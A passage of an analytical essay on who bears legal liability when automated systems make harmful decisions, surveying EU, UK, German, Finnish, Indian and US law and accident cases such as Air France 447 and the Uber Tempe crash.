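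The theory depends on operators taking care. In the model, they take care because carelessness would cost them more than care. But under this rule the manufacturer owes nothing for accidents that a careless operator causes, so it has little reason to make its product safer if operators are routinely careless. The experiments and field records suggest that many reviewers fall short of what a court might expect. The outcome would then depend on whom the law treats as the operator. A benefits office can respond to the threat of liability by giving its officers more time, but an individual officer can't give herself more time and is the least able to pay.

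In the cook's case, a court would probably find the office careless for allowing eight seconds per file. The office would then have to compensate her, and the provider would pay nothing under the residual rule, even though its software counted her wages twice. The provider might still be liable under product liability law, because Guerra and colleagues would leave ordinary malfunctions to that law.

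They also expect manufacturers to collect evidence against operators, for example by building black boxes into cars and decision logs into surgical robots. This would help victims, who usually can't see what happens inside an organisation. A log of the officer's clicks would prove how little time she had spent on the cook. But the manufacturer would decide what to record, and it would have more reason to record how fast the officer clicked than how hard the payslips were to find on its screen.

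Guerra and colleagues acknowledged that no legal system used their rule, so they could only predict its effects. They also assumed competitive markets and operators indifferent to risk. *Robotic Torts* (Guerra, Parisi and colleagues, 2024) combines the proposal with their other work on accidents but still argues for it mainly from theory.

A liability rule can compensate victims without requiring a human reviewer. If a machine runs without an operator, the rule can make the manufacturer strictly liable, with a defence when the victim was careless. A legislature that only wanted to compensate victims could adopt that rule and drop the requirement for human review.

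### When more human input makes responsibility less clear

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) argue that there is a conflict between the law's two demands on human involvement, which are that it should make decisions easier to understand and that it should make someone responsible. They borrow the concept of an oracle machine from the theory of computation. This is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. In their version, the source is a person.

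They distinguish three arrangements. In trivial monitoring, the person can let the program finish or stop it, but can't otherwise change its output. In an endpoint action, the program prompts the person for one answer that affects the output, then stops and adopts that answer. In an involved interaction, the program prompts the person for several such answers, possibly without a fixed limit, and uses each one in its next steps. A route planner, for example, might offer a driver one route to accept or reject, several routes to choose from, or a conversation about where to stop and what to avoid.

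Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction, in which the program asks a person questions as it runs. Each question gives the person some idea of what the program is doing, so one large black box becomes a chain of smaller ones. But when the result is wrong, it is harder to tell which answer or which piece of computation caused it. In the two simpler arrangements, the human's contribution is obvious but the rest of the process is opaque. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between explaining the process and assigning responsibility unavoidable.

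They argue for the trade-off in words but do not prove it as a theorem. Their formalism suggests a way to reduce it. If the program is deterministic and keeps a record, an investigator can change one of the person's answers, run the program again and see whether the result changes. This doesn't work if the new answer leads the program to ask a question it didn't ask the first time, because nobody knows what the person would have said. It also gives an unclear result when two mistakes were each enough to cause the harm. The trade-off therefore exists in complicated cases, but not in every case.

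Clear attribution can also be misleading. It is easy to prove that the officer clicked "refuse", but this doesn't show that she had the knowledge and control that would make it fair to blame her. Chiodo and colleagues warn against scapegoating human reviewers.

Another difficulty is that the formal model assumes a person would give the same answer to the same question under any arrangement. Green and Chen found that people judged more accurately when they made their own prediction before seeing the machine's, so the order changes the answers. Chiodo and colleagues admit that people don't behave like abstract oracles. They point out that someone can answer 20 yes-or-no questions but could not choose from a list of more than a million options, although the two tasks are mathematically equivalent.

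The benefits officer's click counts as an endpoint action because she can turn a refusal into a grant. It would still count if she clicked without looking. The classification describes what a person can change, so a regulator who relied on it would need separate evidence of whether the officer ever used that ability.

Chiodo and colleagues suggest learning from British claims over mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, when nobody can identify the decisive step. Some workers had breathed in asbestos at several workplaces, and no one could prove which exposure had made them ill. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to its share of the exposure. A court could similarly divide the cook's loss between the provider and the benefits office. But influence over a decision is harder to measure than asbestos exposure, so a judge would have to estimate the shares. If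 a statute makes one organisation pay for every wrongful refusal, the victim does not need to identify the decisive step.

### Paying to prove that the human is real

Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, starts from the problem that outsiders cannot tell whether an organisation's human overseers are any good. A regulator can check that a company has appointed and trained someone, but not whether that person could correct the system. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, models one solution, a contract in which the company promises to pay a large sum if its work proves wrong. The penalties in his model are these payments, not fines on reviewers.

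A firm that sells AI-written reports, with human experts ready to step in, may promise to pay clients if a report is faulty. If its experts are capable, it will seldom have to pay, so it can afford to promise more than a firm that has experts in name only. If the promised payment is large enough, clients can tell the two kinds of firm apart.

Compensation for the actual loss is not enough, because clients can't prove every failure. Suppose a client could prove 80% of failures with an independent checker, but its checker uses the same AI model as the firm and misses a quarter of those because it makes the same mistakes. The client can then prove 60% of failures, so the promised sum must be at least 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times the loss to cover it on average.

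English courts may refuse to enforce such a promise. Since the Supreme Court's *Cavendish* ruling of 2015, they strike down a contractual penalty if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party it protects. Bauer assumes that a court would accept the upkeep of human expertise as such an interest only if promises of that kind could really distinguish good firms from bad ones. That in turn depends on how much the market expects courts to enforce. If *m* is the expected payment as a multiple of the loss, the multiple that courts will enforce on average is

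*D*(*m*) = 1 + *λF*(*m*),

where *F*(*m*) is the share of cases in which a promise of that size would work and *λ* is the most that courts would ever add to plain compensation. If *λ* is 3 and half of the promises would work, the average multiple is 2.5.

Expectations in this model can be self-fulfilling. If everyone expects courts to award only compensation, no promise works, so courts see no interest to protect and award only that. But if everyone expects courts to enforce promises to pay four times the loss, the promises work and courts enforce them. With Bauer's figures for England, expectations above 1.77 times the loss rise towards 4, and those below it fall back to 1.

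A firm must also be able to pay what it promises. In January 2026 some insurers began to exclude generative AI from their policies, which reduced the sums that firms could credibly promise. In Bauer's model, if the amount a firm can pay stays at 1.5 times the client's loss for three periods, the market collapses to plain compensation and does not recover when insurance returns, whereas an exclusion of one period does no lasting damage.

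Bauer checked the core of the argument with the proof assistant Lean, so those conclusions follow from the assumptions, but the assumptions are much less secure. Bauer knows of no court that has accepted maintaining professional capability as a legitimate interest, and chose the figures to fit legal sources instead of estimating them from data. Bauer also acknowledges that the tipping point disappears if courts enforce a promise only up to the multiple that the market expected.

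Judges also probably would not ask whether a type of promise separates good firms from bad ones. A court could instead reason that Article 14 of the AI Act already shows that human oversight is worth protecting. Recognition would then not depend on market expectations, and *D*(*m*) would be the same for every *m*. There would be one stable outcome instead of two, and the predicted collapse would not happen.

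Bauer also assumes that firms won't maintain human expertise unless they can prove it to paying clients through a contract, but professional pride, reputation or a regulator might give them other reasons to maintain it. The model also covers only people who can bargain over a contract. A large client could demand that the firm writing its reports promise to pay twice its losses, but the cook never chose the software that refused her and has no contract with the company that made it.

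## Statutes that assign liability when machines decide

The cook has no contract to rely on, so she depends on legislation to make someone pay. Lawmakers who write such a statute choose who is liable, on what condition, and whether the rule needs a human operator to work. The last choice is a test of the liability explanation, because under that explanation a legislature has no reason to require a human once a company must pay regardless.

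### Software as a defective product

In October 2024, the EU adopted a liability rule that applies even without a human operator. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a law from 1985, makes manufacturers strictly liable to people whom their defective products injure. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Products already on the market by then stay under the old rules.

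The directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Suppose a hospital uses software that calculates insulin doses, and a nurse has to confirm each one. One night the software proposes ten times the right dose, the nurse confirms it, and the patient suffers brain damage. The patient must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but the directive helps her at each step:

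- Once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, if necessary in a form she can understand.
- If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the software was defective. It presumes the same if the software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. A tenfold dose might count as an obvious malfunction.
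- If the software was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
- If the case is still too complex for her to prove after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI works.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The manufacturer will also want to blame the nurse. But under Article 13, a third party's mistake that contributed to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient, although national law may let it recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards. Warnings alone do not make a defective product safe. Manufacturers must also allow for foreseeable misuse, and the directive gives the example of a machine operator who loses concentration. The same reasoning should apply to a nurse who confirms hundreds of doses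 a night. This is close to the opposite of a moral crumple zone, because the company cannot reduce what it owes the victim by putting a fallible person between its product and the harm.

The 1985 directive let a manufacturer escape liability by showing that the defect had probably arisen after the sale. The new directive removes this defence where the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates. A company that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

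These rules address much of Matthias's worry about machines that change after they leave the factory, but a manufacturer can still avoid paying by proving that no one could have discovered the defect using the best scientific knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the product. Member states may remove that defence for particular kinds of product.

The directive would probably not help the cook. It covers death, injury (including medically certified harm to mental health), damage to property and loss of private data. Financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not trigger liability on their own. The cook lost money and a rented flat, so she would have a claim only if a doctor certified that the ordeal had made her ill.

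The EU passed its revised Product Liability Directive in the same year as the AI Act. The Act requires human oversight of medical AI and other dangerous products, while the directive makes manufacturers pay for injuries even when no one was at fault. The need for someone to sue therefore cannot be the whole reason for requiring oversight. This argument is weaker for wrongful refusals of benefits, jobs and loans, because victims still rely mostly on national law, where the outcome can depend on whether an employee was careless.

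### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion AI Liability Directive, which would have covered some of those losses through claims based on fault. National law would still have defined fault and the kinds of loss victims could recover, but the directive would have made both easier to prove.

If a company's hiring software rejects an applicant because of her sex, she may be able to show that the company never monitored the software, but not that monitoring would have changed her score. Under the proposal, a court could have ordered disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system. The court would have presumed that the company's breach of duty caused the output if she proved that the duty was meant to prevent such harm, that the company had breached it, that the breach had probably influenced the output, and that the output had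 harmed her.

These duties included human oversight. A provider that designed a high-risk system nobody could effectively oversee would have been at fault for this purpose, and so would a deployer that failed to monitor its system as instructed. Victims could then have used the AI Act's oversight rules in court, which would have given companies a financial reason to make oversight work.

However, the proposal did not cover harm that resulted from a person's own assessment when the AI had only given information or advice. The Commission reasoned that a victim could then trace the harm to a human act in the usual way. An organisation with a reviewer like the benefits officer could have used this exclusion to keep a victim from relying on the presumption. The victim would have had to argue that a click after eight seconds is not an assessment. Courts face the same dispute under Article 22 of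 the GDPR.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, links the withdrawal to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

The European Parliament debated the issue again on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialist group, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, which people call "cheap, dangerous junk" rather than innovation. She wanted a liability act that also covered the development and testing of models. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right group, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe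 a full set of rules.

Kokalari's reply does not address compensation. The AI Act lets regulators fine companies, but the fines go to public funds, and victims still need legal grounds to sue. A better argument for her position is that the product liability directive already covers physical injuries like those suggested by van Sparrentak's charger example. The withdrawal mostly left financial loss and discrimination uncovered, which are also the usual harms in decisions about benefits, credit and jobs.

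### Passengers in the driving seat

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines a "user-in-charge" as a person in an authorised vehicle whose self-driving feature is switched on, who is in a position to take control but is not exercising it.

If the car speeds or jumps a red light while driving itself, she commits no offence, because she is immune from charges that arise from the way the vehicle drives. In other respects the law treats her as the driver, so she can still commit an offence by being drunk or having no licence. She also loses her immunity in four situations:

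- The car has asked her to take over and the time allowed for this has run out.
- She gets out and leaves the car somewhere it is illegal to park.
- The car enters a road without anyone paying the toll.
- She has tampered with the equipment, or knows that someone else has, so that the car drives itself where it is not authorised to.

In court, she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and, in most cases, that the time for taking over had not run out.

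Responsibility for the driving passes to a company. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity" that answers for how the vehicle drives. A vehicle travelling with nobody in charge on board must also have a licensed operator to oversee it. Insurers compensate victims under a 2018 Act, according to Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability*. The vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a standard that 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* quotes. Parliament deferred the immunity, and the government has aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

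British lawmakers thus kept a human in some cars after arranging for others to pay and answer for the driving. The user-in-charge is there to take over, which fits the correction explanation. The handover is the weak point. Bainbridge warned that people take over badly from machines they have not been operating. A user-in-charge who has been looking out of the window becomes liable again just when the car can no longer drive itself. Whether this is fair depends on how much time she has to take over.

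Since 2021, German road traffic law has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas if a natural person, the "technical supervisor", can switch them off and approve manoeuvres from a distance. Suppose a driverless bus stops behind a broken-down lorry and can get past only by crossing a solid white line. The bus proposes the manoeuvre, and the supervisor decides whether to allow it. She does not have to watch the bus continuously. If the bus injures someone, its keeper must pay compensation even without proof of fault, as the keeper of an ordinary car must. The keeper must also insure the supervisor.

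The German supervisor has a more realistic task than the benefits officer, because the vehicle refers only unusual cases to her. Some of these cases also require her permission to depart from a traffic rule, so she sometimes justifies the vehicle's actions as well as correcting them.

Indian law instead requires a driver to keep effective control of the vehicle, so the person in the driving seat has to be driving. The need for someone to sue does not explain this rule well either, because a 2019 reform makes the vehicle's owner or insurer pay fixed sums for death and serious injury without proof of fault. Nitin Gadkari, the transport minister, has opposed driverless cars on the ground that they would put drivers out of work.

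| | Human the law requires | Who compensates an injured person | Does the human answer for the driving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | A user-in-charge who can take over, or a licensed operator if nobody on board is in charge | The insurer | Not while the car drives itself, with a few exceptions |
| Germany | A remote technical supervisor | The keeper, without proof of fault | Only for the supervisor's own failures |
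| India | A driver in effective control | The owner or insurer, in fixed sums without proof of fault; more if someone was at fault | Yes |

In all three countries, an injured person can get some compensation without proving that the human was careless. The rules differ much more in what they require of the human, which suggests that compensation did not determine those requirements.

### No defence that the AI did it

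California changed its law less. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The law prevents a company from escaping liability by arguing that its software acted independently. It applies whether or not a person reviewed the output. It creates no new duty to pay, so the claimant still has to establish liability under ordinary law, for example by proving negligence.

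AB 316 only partly closes the responsibility gap. A defendant can still present evidence that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it. The manufacturer of Matthias's self-adjusting lift, for example, could still argue in California that it could not foresee the delay. A defendant can also point to another person's comparative fault. A software company that can no longer blame its program for a wrongful refusal could therefore still blame the officer who clicked to approve it.

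### Finland's search for an answerable official

Finland had to consider who answers for a machine's decision because its constitution makes officials personally responsible for the lawfulness of their actions. Anyone whose rights an official violates can demand a criminal trial as well as damages. Public bodies may have to pay compensation, but Finnish law has no collective official accountability for a group of officials or an agency as a whole.

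Finland relies heavily on the personal liability of officials. When the GDPR let member states choose whether regulators could fine public bodies, Finland decided against fines and treated this liability as an adequate substitute.

Finnish agencies automated decisions for years without any statute that allowed it. Sofia Heikkonen, Ida Koivisto and Riikka Koulu describe the official response in a report for the Nordic Council of Ministers (2024). In 2018 parliament's Constitutional Law Committee called for a review of whether general legislation was necessary. The Parliamentary Ombudsman began to investigate the tax authority that year and found its automated decisions unlawful because they had no legal basis. In 2019 the Chancellor of Justice, who oversees the legality of official acts, opened an inquiry into the social insurance agency Kela.

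Both inquiries raised concerns about the accountability of officials. If software refuses a claim, no official has made that decision, so it is unclear whom a prosecutor could charge. Criminal law makes this harder because it requires particular certainty about who is responsible. Accountability was one of three problems that led to the reform, along with the missing legal basis and the lack of openness towards the people affected.

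Finland's parliament allowed automated decisions without requiring an official to approve each one, but only where officials could answer for the rules the machines follow. According to *Automated decision-making*, a page by the Finnish pension insurer Varma, parliament approved the law on 23 February 2023 and it took effect on 1 May, with 18 months for agencies to adapt existing systems.

An agency may automate a decision only if the software follows rules that people wrote in advance based on the law. It may not automate a case that calls for discretion or individual assessment unless an official has already handled that part. The agency must tell people that a machine made the decision and let them challenge it free of charge. An official must normally consider the challenge.

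The agency must also document its rules, check the system's quality, correct errors and issue a formal decision to deploy the system. That decision must state who is responsible for each part. An investigator can then trace a wrongful refusal to the rule that produced it and, at least in principle, to the official who was responsible for that rule.

The law excludes machine learning because an official can predict what a written rule will do but may be unable to do so for a trained model, and would then be harder to hold responsible for the result. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, therefore does not use AI that learns for automated decisions and gives cases that need individual assessment to an official.

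In Finland, a decision like the cook's might not need an officer, since adding up wages and comparing them with a limit involves no discretion. If the software counted her March wages twice, the documents should show which rule produced the mistake and who was responsible for that part of the system. An official would consider her challenge. She might still lose her flat while she waited, but she would be more likely to find out what had gone wrong than she is with a letter signed by someone who never opened her file.

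The arrangement has weaknesses. When several people cause a fault together, Finnish law cannot hold them responsible as a group. Officials also have to decide in advance which kinds of case involve no individual judgment, and if they get this wrong, the software will repeat the mistake in every case of that kind. The board that oversees the documentation has few binding powers, and legislators removed some that the government had planned to give it.

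Personal liability may even make the software less safe. Researchers studying aviation and medical accidents have found that fear of punishment discourages staff from reporting mistakes. An official who notices that a rule she approved counts something twice has a reason to keep quiet, though a weaker one if prosecutors pursue only serious carelessness.

The Finnish reform supports part of the liability explanation and undermines the rest. Legislators cared enough about having a human who could answer for a decision that they gave up machine learning. But they found that this person could do so by answering for the rules, so a legislature that wants answerability does not have to involve an official in every decision.

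Tax and customs are exceptions to the rule that an official considers every challenge. Finnish Customs lets a machine resolve some requests for review, but only by granting them, and an official issues every decision that goes against the person. Officials would be just as answerable for a wrongful grant, so accountability does not explain the difference. The difference makes more sense if legislators thought that people whose challenge is about to fail deserve a human's attention.

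### What a provider gains by adding a human

An agency can avoid the Finnish safeguards by giving an official a small role. At PRH, the Finnish patent and registration office, software drafts some decisions that an officer then handles. The law does not count this as automated decision-making, whatever the officer does with the draft, so the duties to document the rules and issue a deployment decision do not apply. A benefits office that used unreliable software could keep an officer just to approve its drafts and face fewer duties than one that let reliable software decide alone.

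American medical law offers companies a similar advantage. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that diagnoses or treats patients as a medical device. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must advise health professionals, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must let the professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations instead of relying mainly on them.

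Suppose a company has a model that recommends doses of a blood thinner. If it connects the model to a pump that delivers the dose, it has to satisfy the FDA's requirements for a device. If it instead shows a doctor the recommendation, with the reasons and the patient's data, it may avoid FDA regulation entirely. Crootof, Kaminski and Price use rules of this kind to show that, besides requiring humans in the loop, the law can encourage companies to add them by offering lighter regulation.

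The exemption depends on what the software allows the doctor to do. Nobody has to show that doctors review the reasons or catch enough errors to make up for the testing the company avoided. If a busy doctor accepts every recommendation, patients are in much the same position as with the pump, but without the FDA's checks on the software.

The FDA saw this danger and cited automation bias in its 2022 guidance. It said that software would generally not qualify for the exemption if it gives a single recommendation or supports urgent decisions. A doctor with several options and some time is more likely to think about them. In January 2026 the agency relaxed part of this approach and said it would not enforce the device rules against some software that offers one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

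Involving a human can also reduce what a company has to pay. When American patients sue over a drug's side effects, the manufacturer can often defend itself by showing that it properly warned the doctor, who was then responsible for advising the patient. Courts have not settled how far this reasoning extends to software. If they apply it widely, a company whose software advises doctors will face less liability risk than one whose software treats patients automatically, even if both use the same model.

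Companies have their own reason to support requiring a human reviewer, because the reviewer moves responsibility away from the provider. But legislators can deny companies this benefit, as the EU did when it decided that a third party's mistake would not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim. They could also grant lighter regulation only to companies that show their reviewers improve results.

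### Making the machine pay

Some lawmakers have considered making the AI itself liable. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether the most sophisticated robots could one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause.

Legal personhood for AI systems has a precedent in companies, which the law already treats as persons. A company has no mind of its own, but it can own property, sign contracts and pay damages. If an AI system had the same status and a fund to draw on, a victim could sue it directly without having to work out whether the programmer, the provider or the deployer was to blame. On this view, there would also be less need for a human whose main purpose is to be liable.

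More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against the proposal in 2018. An expert group advising the Commission concluded in 2019 that legal personality was unnecessary, because existing persons and organisations could and should answer for the harm. By October 2020 the Parliament itself held that AI systems should have no legal personality. A national taskforce in Estonia had reached a similar conclusion in 2019, according to the Nordic Council of Ministers report. It argued that AI carries out tasks that humans have chosen, so the law could attribute its actions to the person or body using it. In the United States, Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting AI legal personhood.

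The main practical objection to making an AI system liable as a legal person is that it may be unable to pay damages. It owns only what someone gives it, and whoever sets it up would prefer to give it little. Suppose a provider turned its benefits software into a legal person with a fund of €50,000, and the software wrongly refused 200 people who each lost €5,000. Together they would have lost €1 million and could recover 5% of it, while the provider kept its profits. Lawmakers could require a larger fund or compulsory insurance, but they can impose either requirement on the provider directly, as they already do when they require car keepers to have insurance.

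Legal personhood would also do nothing for deterrence unless the machine's losses changed how people designed and used it. A company can be deterred because it acts through directors and employees who can lose their jobs or go to prison, but a program has no such people. If lawmakers restored the incentive by making owners answer for the program's conduct, they would again be holding existing persons liable, and the electronic person would only add another defendant.

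## Accidents and lawsuits: who was held liable

A machine can't pay damages or go to prison, so after an accident, victims and prosecutors have to choose which of the people and companies involved to sue or charge. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what happened. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

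Koulu cites Elish as a source for the liability explanation. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since machines can't be, but she objects that "human error" nearly always means the operator's error and hardly ever the designer's or the manager's. She wrote about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and left legal liability aside. She suspected that these perceptions affect what courts do, and lawsuits can help test this.

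### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, two workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were trying to clear a clogged pipe when they accidentally stopped the flow of water that carries heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. Backup water could not get through because someone had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier. The operators faced a mass of alarms, concluded that there was too much water and switched off the remaining emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

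Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been minor, but it also criticised the plant's management and design. Elish thinks this gave too much weight to the last people who touched the controls. No instrument showed them the water level directly, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running.

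The operators took much of the public blame, but they did not pay for the damage. Insurers paid $25 million in 1981 to settle a class action by local people and businesses. In 1984 the plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, pleaded guilty to one criminal charge and no contest to six others over leak tests it had falsified before the accident.

Elish also discusses a case with no moral crumple zone. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong. The story reached the newspapers nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Patients and families sued the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. Elish infers that operators are most at risk of being blamed just after a highly publicised accident,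 before anyone has worked out the cause.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors, called Pitot tubes, of an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected and the aircraft switched to a mode without its usual protection against stalling. One pilot pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down. The warning system made the mistake harder to recognise. When the nose was extremely high, the computer classified the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, but it started again each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose enough for the readings to seem plausible. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

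French accident investigators listed several causes, including training and the feedback the crew received from the aircraft, but American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish traces part of this to the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By this standard, a handover that confuses the pilot is not a malfunction, so only the pilot can be said to have failed.

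The criminal case took almost seventeen years. Investigating judges dismissed it in 2019, an appeal chamber sent it to trial in 2021, and in April 2023 a Paris court acquitted both Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), the trial court found some "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the crash. The prosecution appealed. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies and fined each the maximum of €225,000 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

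The court set out its reasons in Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026). It found four negligent faults by Airbus:

- After the first incidents in which three Pitot tubes failed, Airbus should have arranged for the cockpit display to tell the crew within seconds what had caused the failure.
- It had not introduced a stall recovery procedure before the accident. The court's experts thought the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet.
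- It had classed the failure as "major" when it should have been "hazardous". The lower rating kept the European regulator from ordering changes to procedures and training, and kept the aircraft flying.
- It had been slow to tell airlines what it knew.

Air France had not trained its crews for this situation or learned from reports of similar failures in 2008 and 2009. The judges held that each fault contributed to the deaths indirectly but certainly. They rejected the defence argument that the pilots' mistakes alone had caused the crash and so broke the chain of causation.

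The convictions support Elish's account of what went wrong in the cockpit, because the judges also blamed poor information, poor training and a failure whose seriousness the companies had underestimated. They are also evidence against predicting that courts will follow the headlines and hold only the operator liable. The two companies did try to use the pilots as a crumple zone by shifting the blame onto them. They had some success in the first court, which acquitted them because it found no certain causal link, and different appeal judges might have upheld the acquittal.

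DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) quotes the appeal court as calling the companies "solely and entirely responsible". The findings are less sweeping, since a company can contribute indirectly to a crash in which the pilots also made mistakes. The pilots' union SNPL welcomed the ruling as proof that the accident was more than an isolated human error (*Crash du vol AF447*, 2026). The union was a party to the case and had an interest in that reading.

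Both companies said they would appeal the verdict to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, which reviews points of law. Airbus points out in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the investigating judges in 2019 and the prosecutors at the first trial had taken the opposite view.

The pilots died in the crash and could not be prosecuted, so it is unknown whether a French court would have convicted a surviving pilot alongside the companies. The fines were small, at less than €2,000 per victim for both companies together. Compensation was governed separately by the Montreal Convention, an international treaty. It made an airline liable for a passenger's death up to a fixed limit even if nobody had been careless, and beyond that limit unless the airline could show that neither it nor its staff were at fault. Families could therefore claim against Air France whether they blamed the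 pilots or the sensors.

### The safety driver in Arizona

Uber was testing a self-driving Volvo in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, with one employee, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour and killed her.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away, but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard to soften the impact once it calculated that it could no longer avoid a collision, and left that braking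 to the driver. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them.

Vasquez was looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It named her distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and failure to guard against automation complacency, the drop in attention that comes from watching a machine that usually works. The investigators called long distraction a typical effect of this complacency.

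Uber had made this worse. According to Fortune (2019), less than five months before the crash it had cut the safety drivers in each car from two to one, and the unit running the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. The software Uber wrote after the crash would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

Elish noticed how early Vasquez was blamed. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault, but that he would not rule out charges against the driver. *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian's Self-Driving Car Death* (Meyer, 2019) reported that in March 2019 the county attorney handling the case wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and asked the police to investigate Vasquez further. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty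 to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez's lawyer told the judge that Uber should share the blame, because putting her in the car without a second employee had made a crash inevitable. The prosecutor replied that she "had one job and one job only". According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the authorities said she was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she read work messages on another. If so, her employer's own system was part of the distraction. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided between these accounts.

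This case best fits the crumple zone as a claim about law, but it isn't a pure example. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone could reasonably have responded instantly. If the NTSB is right, Vasquez did not have to, because she had several seconds and a working brake pedal. She was not paying attention, which would have been easier with her phone put away. Her treatment was unfair compared with Uber's, because the company had at least as much control over the risk and had made several decisions about it in advance, with time to think, while she made hers during a dull evening shift.

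Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks for an undisclosed sum. The driver got a criminal record, and the company bore the civil claim. Vicarious liability would have produced roughly the same result even if Uber had run the tests well.

### A jury divides the fault

In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

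McGee had more control than Vasquez. He had to supervise Autopilot, he owned the car, and his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of speed. Tesla based its defence on this. The plaintiffs argued that the company had marketed Autopilot in a way that led drivers to trust it too much, and had let them use it on roads it wasn't designed for.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to the driver, McGee, and 33% to Tesla. The total loss was about $129 million. Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share, so Tesla owed about $43 million of that. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others, against Tesla alone. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) presents the division of fault as a warning that blaming the driver may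 not work with juries.

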